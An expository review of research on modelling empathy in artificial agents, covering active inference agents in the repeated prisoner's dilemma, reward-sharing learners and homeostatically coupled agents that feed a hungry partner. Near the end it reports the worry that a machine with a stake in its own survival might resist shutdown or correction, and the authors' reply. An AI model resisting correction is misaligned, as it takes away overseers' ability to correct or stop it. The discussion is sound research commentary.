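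Aiming for a neutral value is different from minimizing a weighted average. If neutral means that neither player is ahead, an agent aiming for it in the prisoner's dilemma would be as satisfied when both players earned 1 as when both earned 3. An agent with λ = 0.5 would prefer that both earned 3. It would also give up a payoff of 3 whenever doing so gave its partner more than 3, however far behind it already was.

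Esaki and colleagues say they have not yet applied their framework to uncertainty about deeper goals and values. This limitation matters for any rule that includes G_other, because the agent has to score outcomes by the other's preferences and may be wrong about them.

Okada and Yanagisawa (2022), in *Modeling Human Prediction and Robot Compassion for Passing Behavior*, tested this kind of mistake in a simulation of a robot and a person walking towards each other along a corridor, both modelled as active inference agents. The simulated person wanted either to walk straight ahead or to do so along one side. They define compassion as understanding what the person would like to happen and making it a motive alongside the robot's own goal. They ran each condition 50 times, with a robot that had no compassion, one that had the person's preference right, and one that had it wrong.

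One measure was how smoothly the person moved, based on changes of direction. The other, an index called affective charge, was how far the person's surprise fell in the way the person expected. The compassionate robot made a smooth encounter more likely and improved both measures. Even the robot with the wrong preference sometimes reduced the person's surprise more than the robot without compassion did.

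This last result is encouraging but may not extend far. The two preferences were similar, since both involved walking straight ahead, and a robot trying to help with either has some reason to keep out of the way. Steering around people would do little for someone who wanted to stop the robot and ask for directions.

The person in the corridor was also simulated, so a fall in "surprise" means that the robot's behaviour suited the model Okada and Yanagisawa had written for the person. They planned an experiment with real people, who would either walk past a robot or watch an encounter. They also pointed out that the robot predicted the person's next move without considering what the person would prefer to do, so even a robot acting for the person's benefit could mispredict which way they would step.

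## Tests of the weighted rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even if neither gives any weight to the other's payoff. A test of the weighted rule therefore has to compare agents with and without an empathy weight.

### Cooperation without an empathy weight

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) describes agents that care only about their own payoffs. Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1. The agents have no model of their partner's beliefs or wishes. Each agent sees the result of the last round and counts how often each result follows each of its own moves. At first it assigns equal probability to its partner cooperating or defecting. In each round it looks one step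 ahead and takes the action with the lower expected free energy.

Two identical agents start by defecting, since defecting might earn 4 and cooperating might earn only 1. They learn to expect that defection will be met with defection. Eventually both try cooperating, in the same round because they are identical. Each then defects to exploit the other's cooperation, which returns them to mutual defection. They switch between cooperating and defecting until they learn that defecting after mutual cooperation leads only to mutual defection, and then they cooperate in every round. A higher learning rate speeds this up but doesn't change the order of events.

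An agent first tries cooperating because options with uncertain outcomes score better under expected free energy, which is also why a coin flip between warm and cold scored as well as guaranteed warmth. An agent that has never cooperated expects cooperating to earn 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2. Defecting always has an expected payoff slightly above 2, so an agent that maximized expected payoff would never cooperate. Under expected free energy, however, cooperating scores better once the agent is nearly certain that defecting will earn 2. With these payoffs, that happens when the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating when it defects falls to about 0.14.

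Identical agents also reach cooperation more easily. If one agent learns faster, it tries cooperating while its partner is still defecting, so it learns that cooperation gets exploited and its partner learns that defection is rewarded. Some of these pairs eventually cooperate in the same round and then settle on cooperation, while others defect permanently. Demekas and colleagues found that randomness in the agents' choices helped more pairs escape mutual defection.

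In another test, a trained agent with learning switched off played a partner that moved at random. The agent cooperated after rounds in which both had made the same move and defected after the rest, a strategy known as Pavlov. A Pavlov player that defects once against a partner who always cooperates will keep defecting. It cooperates with another Pavlov player only because that player would respond to a defection by defecting.

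### How much weight two like agents need

Albarracin and colleagues' agents model their partners and score actions with the weighted rule. In the August revision of their paper, two agents with the same λ cooperated more often as λ rose. The table shows the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, alongside the result of a simple calculation. The calculation uses the formula given earlier for the probability of cooperating, with a precision of 4, and assumes that each agent correctly predicts how often its partner cooperates.

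| λ of both agents | Mutual cooperation, simulated | Mutual cooperation, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The close match means the one-round rule accounts for nearly all of the agents' behaviour here. Their more elaborate mechanisms for learning about each other make little difference beyond giving them a realistic forecast.

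Albarracin and colleagues define the transition to cooperation as the value of λ at which mutual cooperation rises fastest. They derive a value of 0.451 by treating the two agents' choices as independent and using the fixed response probabilities mentioned earlier, 0.881 and 0.998. At that λ, each agent would cooperate two thirds of the time, so both would cooperate in 44% of rounds. The simulated pairs reached that level at a λ between 0.3 and 0.4, and the calculation in the table puts the fastest rise at about 0.40, so the derived value is only a rough guide.

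The transition also depends on the partner. By the same calculation, an agent whose partner has the same λ cooperates half the time at λ = 0.30. If the partner's λ is 0.5, the agent needs a λ of about 0.40 to cooperate that often, because it expects more cooperation and so has more to gain by defecting. Albarracin and colleagues therefore say that there is no single critical amount of empathy.

Cooperation rises steeply but smoothly, as the softmax function implies. They compare this rise to a phase transition, such as water freezing, but their test counts against a literal reading. They ran pairs without partner learning for 200, 350 and 500 rounds, 30 times at each value of λ, and calculated a statistic that physicists use to detect phase transitions. Away from the transition, the statistic stays at about 0.67. Near the transition, it dipped to 0.17 in the shortest games but only to 0.48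 and 0.55 in the longer ones. At a true phase transition, the curves for different game lengths would cross near a common value.

The first version of the paper, from February, reported much more cooperation at low values of λ. With λ = 0.3, both agents cooperated in 78% of rounds, averaged over 20 games of 100 rounds, compared with 19.5% in the revision. This is probably because the earlier agents used a fixed model of a self-interested partner, and so always expected defection. At λ = 0.3, an agent that is sure its partner will defect cooperates with probability 0.88, so two such agents both cooperate in 78% of rounds. Agents in the revision learn from their partner's past moves that cooperation is likely, which makes defection more tempting. Agents with accurate expectations therefore need more empathy to cooperate than agents that wrongly expect defection.

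### Prediction without valuation

Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent to separate the effect of predicting a partner from that of valuing its payoffs. Each agent played against a copy of itself. The first kind neither learned about its partner nor gave weight to the partner's payoffs. The second learned about its partner but gave the partner's payoffs no weight (λ = 0). The third had the same ability to learn and a λ of 0.6. Pairs of the first two kinds never mutually cooperated, while pairs of the third kind cooperated in 95% of rounds.

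The second and third kinds of agent differ only in λ, so comparing them isolates its effect. But the result was easy to predict from the formula. With λ = 0, the advantage of cooperating is −q − 1, which is negative whatever the agent predicts, so an agent that looks only one round ahead will nearly always defect. The experiment confirms that the program follows the formula. It doesn't show that agents in general need an empathy weight to cooperate, and Demekas and colleagues' agents cooperated without one.

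Albarracin and colleagues expect the same separation in any design that predicts the partner with one component and weighs the partner's outcomes with another, and they don't claim that it is special to active inference.

The three-way comparison leaves out agents that value their partners' payoffs without learning about those partners, but another set of simulations in the revision tests such agents. With learning switched off and λ at 0.5, pairs cooperated in practically every round of 100-round games, averaged over 20 runs. So concern can produce cooperation without learning, though these agents still relied on a fixed forecast of what their partners would do.

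The two versions report different effects of learning. In the first, learning reduced cooperation from 45.0% to 43.2% at λ = 0.2 and from 87.0% to 85.6% at λ = 0.3. Albarracin and colleagues concluded that understanding a partner better can make an agent better at exploiting them. In the revision, learning modestly increased mutual cooperation with a cooperative partner, mostly near the transition, though agents with little empathy still usually defected.

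The one-round formula predicts a decrease, because an agent that becomes surer of its partner's cooperation needs a higher λ to cooperate in return. The increase must therefore come from another part of the program. It may come from the bonus for learning about the partner, which can favour either action.

### Helping a partner that never helps back

Albarracin and colleagues report that an agent with λ = 0.6 earned an average of about 4.9 less per round than its self-interested partner, where the largest possible gap is 5.

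This agent also played ten games of 100 rounds against each of the partners that followed fixed strategies. It looked one round ahead and learned about its partner as it played. It cooperated in 97–100% of rounds with every partner. Against a partner that always defected, it earned 0.00 per round and the partner earned 5.00.

The agent cooperated even though it accurately predicted that this partner would defect. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster would score 0 and one that always gave even odds would score 0.25.

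This follows from the formula. The λ an agent needs to favour cooperating is never above 0.4 and falls when it expects defection. An agent with λ = 0.6 therefore favours cooperating whatever it predicts, so better forecasting would not protect it from a partner who defects. With a precision of 4, it cooperates with probability 0.982 if it is sure its partner will cooperate and 0.9997 if it is sure its partner will defect.

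The agent does well by its own standard even when it is exploited. It weights its own payoff of 0 at 40% and its partner's payoff of 5 at 60%, for a total of 3. Mutual cooperation also gives it 3, while mutual defection gives it only 1. An agent with λ above 0.6 would prefer being exploited to mutual cooperation, because the rule gives weight to the partner's payoff but not to fairness.

The two players together earn 5 when the agent is exploited and only 2 when both defect, which could be a defense of the agent's behavior. Giving without return might be right if the partner were starving and the agent well fed, but the game includes no such difference in need. An agent that never responds to defection also gives a partner that learns from experience no reason to stop defecting.

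An agent that cares somewhat about its partner can still exploit one that cares more. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.3 meets one with λ = 0.5, and both come to forecast each other accurately. By the calculation used for the table, the 0.3 agent would cooperate half the time with another 0.3 agent, but only 12% of the time with the 0.5 agent. The 0.5 agent would cooperate in more than 99% of rounds and earn about 4.4 less per round than its partner. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, the less empathic agent also systematically exploited the more empathic one when their weights were far apart.

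The same feature makes highly empathic pairs quick to forgive. If one agent defects by chance, the other becomes less confident that its partner will cooperate next time, which makes cooperating more attractive. In the first version's example runs, pairs with λ = 0.7 soon returned to cooperation after an isolated defection, while pairs with little empathy usually did not. Agents that don't respond to provocation avoid starting feuds, but they also can't defend themselves.

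Among the fixed strategies, only tit-for-tat gave both players a good result. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat and the empathic agent each averaged 2.98 per round, close to the 3 they would earn if both always cooperated. The empathic agent treated tit-for-tat almost exactly as it treated the partner that always defected. The results differed only because tit-for-tat returned the empathic agent's cooperation.

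### Planning further ahead

The agents described so far plan only one round ahead. In the first version of the paper, Albarracin and colleagues reported that planning further ahead made cooperation less common. When the horizon increased from one round to three, mutual cooperation fell from 78.2% to 59.7% at λ = 0.3 and from 97.0% to 78.8% at λ = 0.4. The λ needed for cooperation in at least 80% of rounds rose from 0.35 to 0.45. They concluded that a more capable planner needs more empathy, and presented this as a formal version of the worry that more capable AI systems may be harder to align.

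The revision contains results that help explain the drop. Albarracin and colleagues varied both the horizon and the payoffs, using agents with a fixed model of their partner. They tested the standard payoffs, the weak-temptation payoffs that Demekas and colleagues used, and a high-temptation game in which mutual cooperation earns 5, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 8 and a lone cooperator 0. Each result is an average over 20 runs of 100 rounds. The numbers in brackets come from a calculation in which planning has no strategic effect. It assumes that both agents expect defection, that only one plans ahead, and that the planner's precision of 4 is divided by the number of rounds in its plan.

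| Game and λ | 1 round ahead | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.3 | 0.78 (0.78) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.60 (0.58) | 0.56 (0.55) |
| Standard, 0.5 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.83 (0.82) |
| Weak temptation, 0.3 | 0.17 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.19) | 0.20 (0.19) |
| High temptation, 0.3 | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.94 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.86) | 0.81 (0.80) |

The calculation fits every row closely. Planning seems to have reduced cooperation in these runs by making the planner choose more randomly. This randomness made agents that nearly always cooperated defect more often, though it slightly increased cooperation in the weak-temptation game at λ = 0.3, where the agent usually defected. In these results, planning weakens the agent's existing preference between the two actions, whereas Albarracin and colleagues say that planning amplifies it.

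The February version divided each plan's total score by its length, which has this effect. The revised formula omits the division, but the revision's results for the standard game match the February figures, so those runs probably still used it. The first version's warning about capable planners therefore has little support from its own results.

Surprisingly, raising the temptation to defect increased mutual cooperation from 0.78 to 0.99 at λ = 0.3 with agents looking one round ahead. A partner that defects against a cooperator earns 8 in the high-temptation game instead of 5, so an agent that expects defection and cares about its partner has more reason to cooperate.

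Albarracin and colleagues now report a smaller effect for agents that do learn about their partners. When two agents had the same λ but different planning horizons, deeper planning slightly lowered cooperation near the transition but did not change the λ needed for reliable cooperation, at least among the values they tested.

They attribute this to the partner's weak reciprocity. Cooperating now does little to make such a partner cooperate later, and under the rule it can make later cooperation less likely. For example, a partner with λ = 0.3 is much more likely to cooperate if it expects the agent to defect. A planner that accounted for this would have a reason to keep its partner expecting defection.

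A tit-for-tat partner reverses the effect. Albarracin and colleagues paired this partner with an agent whose λ was 0.3 and ran ten 60-round games at each planning horizon. Planning further ahead raised both the agent's cooperation rate, from 0.470 to 0.947, and its payoff.

The lower figure is about what the one-round rule predicts. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates as often as the agent does, and at λ = 0.3 an agent with an accurate forecast settles at a cooperation rate of 0.5. If the agent looks another round ahead, the best blended score it can get in that round is 3.5 if it cooperates now, because its partner will then cooperate, and 1.5 if it defects now, because its partner will then defect. The difference of 2 easily outweighs what the agent could gain by defecting now.

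A purely self-interested planner would reach the same decision if it understood tit-for-tat. When its partner is about to cooperate, cooperating once and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, whereas defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Because it replans every round, it would keep postponing the defection. High cooperation with tit-for-tat is therefore evidence of foresight rather than concern for the partner. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that, in lasting relationships, patient self-interest might account for part of what they attribute to λ.

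The revision claims that planning makes an agent more responsive to what it expects its partner to do later, and that whether this helps the partner depends on how the partner reacts. It drops the earlier, stronger claim that planning undermines cooperation.

### A weight that responds to the partner

Albarracin and colleagues suggest protecting empathic agents by letting λ depend on what the agents infer about their partners. An agent could lower its λ when a partner keeps exploiting it and raise it when the partner reciprocates. They had not implemented this. They also mention their group's work on an agent whose λ depends on its own resources rather than on its partner's behavior.

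Under the standard payoffs, λ would have to be above 0.4 with a reliable cooperator and below 0.2 with a constant defector. If λ fell only slightly after each betrayal, an agent that started at 0.6 would remain exploitable for some time.

A large reduction in λ brings a different risk, because two well-meaning agents could end up in the kind of feud that a fixed λ prevents. Suppose an agent sets its λ to the expected value of its partner's. It believes that the partner expects cooperation, and it gives a probability of 0.9 to the partner having λ = 0.5 and 0.1 to its having λ = 0. The agent's own λ is then 0.45, and it cooperates with probability 0.86. If the partner defects once, which a partner with λ = 0.5 does about 12% of the time in this situation, the agent's probability that the partner has λ = 0.5 falls to 0.52. The agent's own λ falls to 0.26, and it cooperates in the next round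 with probability 0.34. If the agent then defects, a partner that follows the same rule may lower its own λ and defect in turn.

The agent would also have to infer its partner's λ from behaviour, and it can't tell concern from a general tendency to cooperate. A selfish partner that cooperated just enough to look caring could keep the agent's λ high. A partner that cared but was unable to help would look selfish, and the agent would withdraw its concern even though that partner might need it most.

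Matsumura and colleagues' active inference robots already adjusted to others in some way, behaving less socially among selfish agents. No later active inference model appears to have made λ depend on the partner's inferred λ, as Albarracin and colleagues propose. The closest working example comes from reinforcement learning and predates their paper. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) built LASE, an agent that gives other players a share of its reward. It sets each player's share by estimating how much that player's action helped it compared with what the player might have done instead.

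For two players, the share is

w = [Q(actual action) − average Q over the partner's possible actions] / (highest Q − lowest Q)

Q is LASE's own expected total reward, given both players' moves. The average weights each of the partner's possible actions by the probability LASE assigned to it, and the highest and lowest values are taken over the same actions. LASE sets negative values of w to zero, so a partner whose action is worse for LASE than expected gets nothing.

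If the partner can only help or not help, and it helps, the formula reduces to w = 1 − q, where q is the probability LASE gave to being helped. The more LASE expected the help, the less it gives in return. It gives half of its reward to a partner it expected to help with probability 0.5, a tenth if the probability was 0.9, and nothing if the help was certain. Kong and colleagues compare the larger share given for unexpected help to the special pleasure people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them.

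In Kong and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LASE agents settled on cooperating more than half the time, whereas ordinary self-interested learners converged on defection. They also tested LASE in four larger games played on grids. In one, two players collect coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Kong and colleagues report that LASE promoted cooperation without making the results less fair, and adapted to different kinds of partner.

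With LASE, an agent can adjust its generosity to its partner's behaviour and still cooperate. But its gifts are closer to reciprocity than to empathic concern, because they depend on what the partner has done for the agent rather than on how the partner is doing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) goes further in this direction and aims to make an agent cooperate without being exploited while it learns only from its own reward.

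An adjustable λ would make the agent's help something between an exchange and unconditional concern. A designer could set a minimum λ so that the agent still helped an ungrateful partner when the partner would gain a lot and the agent would lose little. With a minimum of 0.1, the agent would give up 1 unit only if its partner gained more than 9. A partner that always defected in the standard game would then get little from the agent, because cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 unit and gains the partner only 4.

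### What two players and two actions leave out

The prisoner's dilemma makes helping unusually simple. Cooperating always benefits the partner, and the agent knows this. Both players use the same payoff table, so the agent never has to work out what its partner wants and can't harm the partner through a misunderstanding. In most real situations, a helper with a high λ and a mistaken idea of what someone wants could do more damage than one who doesn't care.

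Both players also see each other's moves perfectly. If agents sometimes mistook cooperation for defection, the mistakes would do more harm when λ is adjustable than when it is fixed. An agent with a fixed λ well above the threshold would cooperate anyway, but one that adjusts λ would count each mistake as evidence that its partner doesn't care.

The λ an agent needs to favour cooperating also depends on the game, so a designer couldn't choose a safe value from these experiments and use it elsewhere. In the standard game, the λ needed ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the agent's forecast. It is always one third in the weak-temptation game and ranges from 0.125 to 0.375 in the high-temptation game. An agent with λ = 0.25 would therefore favour cooperating with a player certain to defect in the standard and high-temptation games, but not in the weak-temptation game.

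The players can't leave the game, and nobody else is watching. People who are exploited often find a different partner, which would protect a caring agent without making it care less. Albarracin and colleagues suggest adding reputation, so that third parties can see how a player has behaved. They expect this to lower the λ needed for cooperation, because even a self-interested planner could foresee that defecting would hurt its own interests.

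They also propose moving to grid worlds in which agents gather resources and choose their own partners, so that defection is a pattern of behaviour instead of a single labelled move. They would then add tasks in which each agent knows something the other doesn't and the agents have to communicate. Planning would be harder in such settings. With two actions, there are 1,024 possible ten-round plans to score, and with five actions there would be almost 10 million.

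## Making another's needs part of what an agent regulates

Several researchers propose that an agent cares about someone when that person's condition becomes one more quantity the agent has to keep in range, like its own temperature or blood sugar. For example, a parent might be unable to relax while their baby is crying. Under the weighted rule, a designer decides how much the other agent counts, whereas in this proposal the agent helps to bring a quantity it regulates back into range, as it does when it eats.

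### Two hungry agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested the proposal with simulated agents that get hungry. They based the set-up on Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shared it through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, describe the same simulations more fully and add agents that must judge each other's hunger from outward signs.

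In the simplest world, an agent called the Possessor has food, and an agent called the Partner can't reach it or take any action. At each step, the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, so it usually ends within a few dozen steps if the Partner never eats.

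The Possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward depends on its drive, D, which measures how far it is from a healthy state:

reward = β [D(before) − D(after)]

Here β is a positive constant. In this world, the drive D is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy. D is therefore 3.00 when the agent is hungry and 0.05 when it is fed.

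Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, training each 20 times:

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food; runs stay short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the Partner is hungry; long runs |
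| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the Partner is hungry; long runs |

In the last two versions, the Possessor's drive is

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 D(Partner)

A one-step calculation shows why this changes the Possessor's behaviour. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. Passing the food leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of going hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29, but feeding the Partner lowers the shared part of the drive by 1.47. Any coupling weight above 0.1 would therefore favour passing. If both are hungry, the Possessor eats first, because its own hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's.

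Yoshida and Man point out that a Possessor with no coupling always does best by eating. The failure of the first two versions therefore follows from the rules of this world, much as defection in the prisoner's dilemma followed from setting λ to 0.

The other two worlds are less predictable. In one, the Possessor walks along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner at the left. Energy is now a continuous number that should stay near 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1. A round trip to feed the Partner takes about ten steps, and each agent needs a meal only every 33 steps, so the Possessor has time to feed both.

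In the remaining world, both agents move freely over a flat field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and accidents occasionally drop a healthy agent to that level. It then dies in about 300 steps unless the other agent brings it food. Yoshida and Man show one such rescue, in which an agent fetches food for its stranded partner, which then starts moving again. In both worlds, only coupled agents learned to help.

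### Why self-interest did not lead to sharing

The partner's death ends the run for both agents, but this gives a well-fed, uncoupled Possessor little reason to feed its partner. The published reward counts only improvements in drive, and a well-fed Possessor has almost nothing left to improve, so it loses almost no reward when the run stops.

Agents on the open field had little to gain from helping others in the hope of being helped later. They discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so they looked only roughly 100 steps ahead, and each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. The experiments therefore show that coupling is enough to produce helping in these worlds, but uncoupled agents might also help if they valued survival and planned further ahead.

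These agents use reinforcement learning rather than active inference. They have no explicit generative model and get no reward for reducing uncertainty. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts a neural network to increase the reward it collects. But the drive in the simplest world is exactly the surprise of an outcome under the agent's preferences, a quantity that active inference agents also use. An active inference agent whose preferences covered only its own energy would have just as little reason to pass the food. The experiments can't show how curiosity about the Partner would affect the results, or whether an active inference agent could learn the harder worlds.

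### Reading hunger from an expression

The simulation described so far gave each coupled agent its partner's true energy. In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man replaced this with an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from an agent's energy. Both agents have the same network, as members of one species might have similar faces. The Possessor sees its own expression and knows its own energy, so it can train a decoder to recover energy from expression, then apply it to the Partner's expression. This method again relies on the "you are like me" assumption, and it resembles the proposal by Ondobaka and colleagues that people infer others' bodily states using a model of their own bodies.

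Yoshida and Man tested trained and untrained decoders in the five-position world. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 trials.

| Possessor | Decoder trained | Decoder untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled, sees the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Uncoupled, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, sees neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
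| Coupled, sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

With an uncoupled Possessor, the Partner lasted about as long as it would have if it had started with an energy of 0 and never eaten, which is 333 steps. The uncoupled Possessor let the Partner starve even though it could read the Partner's hunger.

Surprisingly, coupled agents with untrained decoders also kept their partners alive for much longer, although not in the simplest world. Yoshida and Man suspect the effect has to do with energy being continuous here, but they leave the question open. An untrained decoder is a random function, and in some trials its output may happen to improve when the Partner eats, which would be enough to reward feeding. The wide intervals would fit this kind of luck, good in some trials and bad in others.

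### Sharing a drive without sharing a body

In Yoshida and Man's formula, the Partner's hunger raises the Possessor's drive but does not change the Possessor's energy. This is a narrower connection than the coupled internal states they describe. The formula is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0.5, so it gives the same priorities as the weighted rule with λ = 1/3. The difference is that its numbers come from a simulated body instead of a payoff table.

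This narrower link may be why the rescues worked. If half of a stranded agent's deficit really passed into its partner's body, a blue agent stranded at −0.7 would pull a red agent at −0.4 down to −0.75. The red agent would then be unable to move, and both would starve. Similarly, a nurse can take on so much of patients' distress that the nurse can no longer do the job.

In *Engineering Compassion*, an essay on Buddhism and AI alignment, Sullberg argues that a compassionate system needs equanimity. It should be able to model another's stress and act on it without being coupled to it, so that it stays steady and can bear suffering it can't relieve. Yoshida and Man's coupling partly meets this requirement, despite its name. If nothing can help the Partner, its drive adds the same amount before and after every action, so the reward is unaffected and the Possessor can attend to whatever it can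 still improve.

### Agents that can die

Yoshida and Man put the coupling in by hand. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how an agent might acquire it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An embodied agent's sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the world, so the world can damage them.
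2. Some damage is irreversible, and the limiting case is death, after which no action makes any difference.
3. An agent that wants to last should therefore keep many futures open and stay able to choose among them. Researchers call this capacity empowerment, and a dead agent has none.
4. Other agents can open up futures or close them off. In the long run, cooperation usually leaves everyone with more options than conflict.
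5. A vulnerable agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so control can't draw a sharp line around the self. Other agents that are reliable and well coordinated with it may come to count as part of it.

In this argument, the agent has two reasons to help others. At step 4, it protects them because they are useful to it, as a climber looks after the person holding the rope. At step 5, it protects them as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that such care is partly instrumental and think coordination can lead from the first reason to the second.

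They cite two simulations as support. One is by Yoshida and Man. In the other, an agent that seeks to maximize the variety of its future actions and states shares a world with a pet. When the agent's representation includes the pet's states, the agent gives up some of its own freedom so that the pet can move around more. In both simulations, though, the programmer had already included the other creature in what the agent was trying to improve. Neither shows an agent that starts out merely vulnerable expanding its self-boundary to include someone else.

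Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they suggest building simulations in which hunger blurs an agent's vision, injuries disable its joints and stress disturbs its decisions. They leave open whether maximizing empowerment would lead to care in such worlds, what would happen under competition, and how agents with different bodies would treat each other. A useful test would be to give agents a strong reason to survive, vary how much they need each other, and check whether they still help a partner who is no longer useful.

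That last condition matters because, on this account, the self expands towards those who are reliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as a setting where machines will have to care for people. A patient with dementia may be unpredictable, unable to coordinate and of no help to the robot, and so would qualify less well as part of the robot's self than its own wheels would.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a machine with a stake in its own survival might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities, though nobody has tested this either.

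### The range of things an agent works towards

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, apply the idea of regulation to goals of every size. They define stress as the gap between the current state and the best one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to identify stress and find ways to relieve it. Yoshida and Man's drive is a simple case in which the gap is hunger. Log evidence, as a measure of wellbeing, also reflects a gap between what an agent expects and what it gets, but Doctor and colleagues give no general formula for stress.

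Doctor and colleagues compare agents by their "cognitive light cones". In physics, a light cone marks which events a signal could reach or come from. A cognitive light cone marks the largest goals an agent can work towards, in space and time. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it over a short period. A dog has a wider range, but probably can't care about something 100 miles away and two months from now. People work on projects that will outlast them. An agent can also care about things it can't affect, as when someone worries about a distant war. Doctor and colleagues therefore draw one cone for what an agent cares about and another for what it can physically reach.

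Yoshida and Man's results show that an agent can sense another's need without acting on it. The uncoupled Possessor had a sensor for the Partner's hunger but ignored it. The view that an agent extends its concern to others when the sensors it uses to check its own state turn outwards is therefore incomplete. The agent must also include the signal when it compares how things are with how they should be, and treat any difference as an error.

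Doctor and colleagues give living tissue as an example of the complete process. Channels called gap junctions let molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of its neighbour. If an injury sends a pulse of calcium through several connected cells, none of them can detect where it started. A cell that harmed its neighbour would itself be affected within seconds. Doctor and colleagues say that the cells cooperate because the self they serve has become larger, not because they have become less selfish.

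In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, which is the widest possible concern. The vow doesn't extend a person's limited reach, but it removes any limit on their concern. Doctor and colleagues propose the vow as a design principle for AI, with agents adopting the goal of enlarging their goals to include the stress of others. They expect such an agent to keep becoming more intelligent because larger goals are harder to achieve.

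Doctor and colleagues consider a counterexample, the demon Māra, who tries to keep every being from awakening. Māra's concern also covers everyone, everywhere, so a light cone that measured only the extent of concern couldn't distinguish the demon from the bodhisattva. They reply that Māra merely wants to preserve the status quo, which requires less understanding and less change than helping beings flourish. This seems hasty, because a jailer who must foil every escape has to be as inventive as the prisoners. Even if Māra were less intelligent, the size of the cone still wouldn't show whether an agent relieves stress or prolongs it.

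### Loosening the boundary between self and world

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, a paper they later retitled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, try to write these ideas into active inference. They want an AI system to see the division between itself and others as useful but not fundamental, so that it would have no separate self to favour. Their formula is

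F = E[ln q(s, e) − ln p(o|s, e, γₑ) − ln p(s|e) − ln p(e)]

Here s stands for the agent's own states, e for those of its environment, and q(s, e) for its beliefs about both together. E averages over those beliefs. The precision γₑ sets how confident the agent is in what the environment contributes to its observations.

This is ordinary variational free energy for a model with two sets of hidden states. The agent treats itself and its surroundings as dependent on each other, but that doesn't require concern for anyone else. A pickpocket also needs an accurate joint model of his own fingers and someone else's coat. The formula doesn't make the environment's states good or bad. Laukkonen and colleagues say one could lower the precision of any variable that represents a rigid self–other boundary, but the formula contains no such variable.

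For care, they add the wellbeing of others, w, and the agent's policies, u:

F = E[ln q(s, w, u) − ln p(o|s, w, γw) − ln p(s, w|u) − ln p(u)]

The agent assigns a high precision γw to signals of distress, so it gives them more weight when updating its beliefs. Suppose a person cries with probability 0.8 when distressed and 0.2 otherwise, and the agent initially gives distress a probability of 0.2. Hearing the person cry raises that probability to 0.5, or to 0.8 if the agent doubles the signal's precision.

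Reading distress accurately doesn't give the agent a reason to relieve it. Laukkonen and colleagues intend free energy to fall only when both the agent's and others' bodily needs are closer to being met. To achieve this, the designer would have to build in a preference for high w by assigning higher probability to policies that lead to it. The formula's last two terms could include such a preference but don't specify one.

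Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that benevolent goals should exist at many timescales, so that an agent can accept a child's frustration today for the sake of what the child learns. A more developed agent might hold the prior belief that all sentient beings are trying to minimize free energy and that they do so best in harmony. This belief could make the agent cooperative, but if the agent found a case where exploiting others worked better, it would have evidence against the belief.

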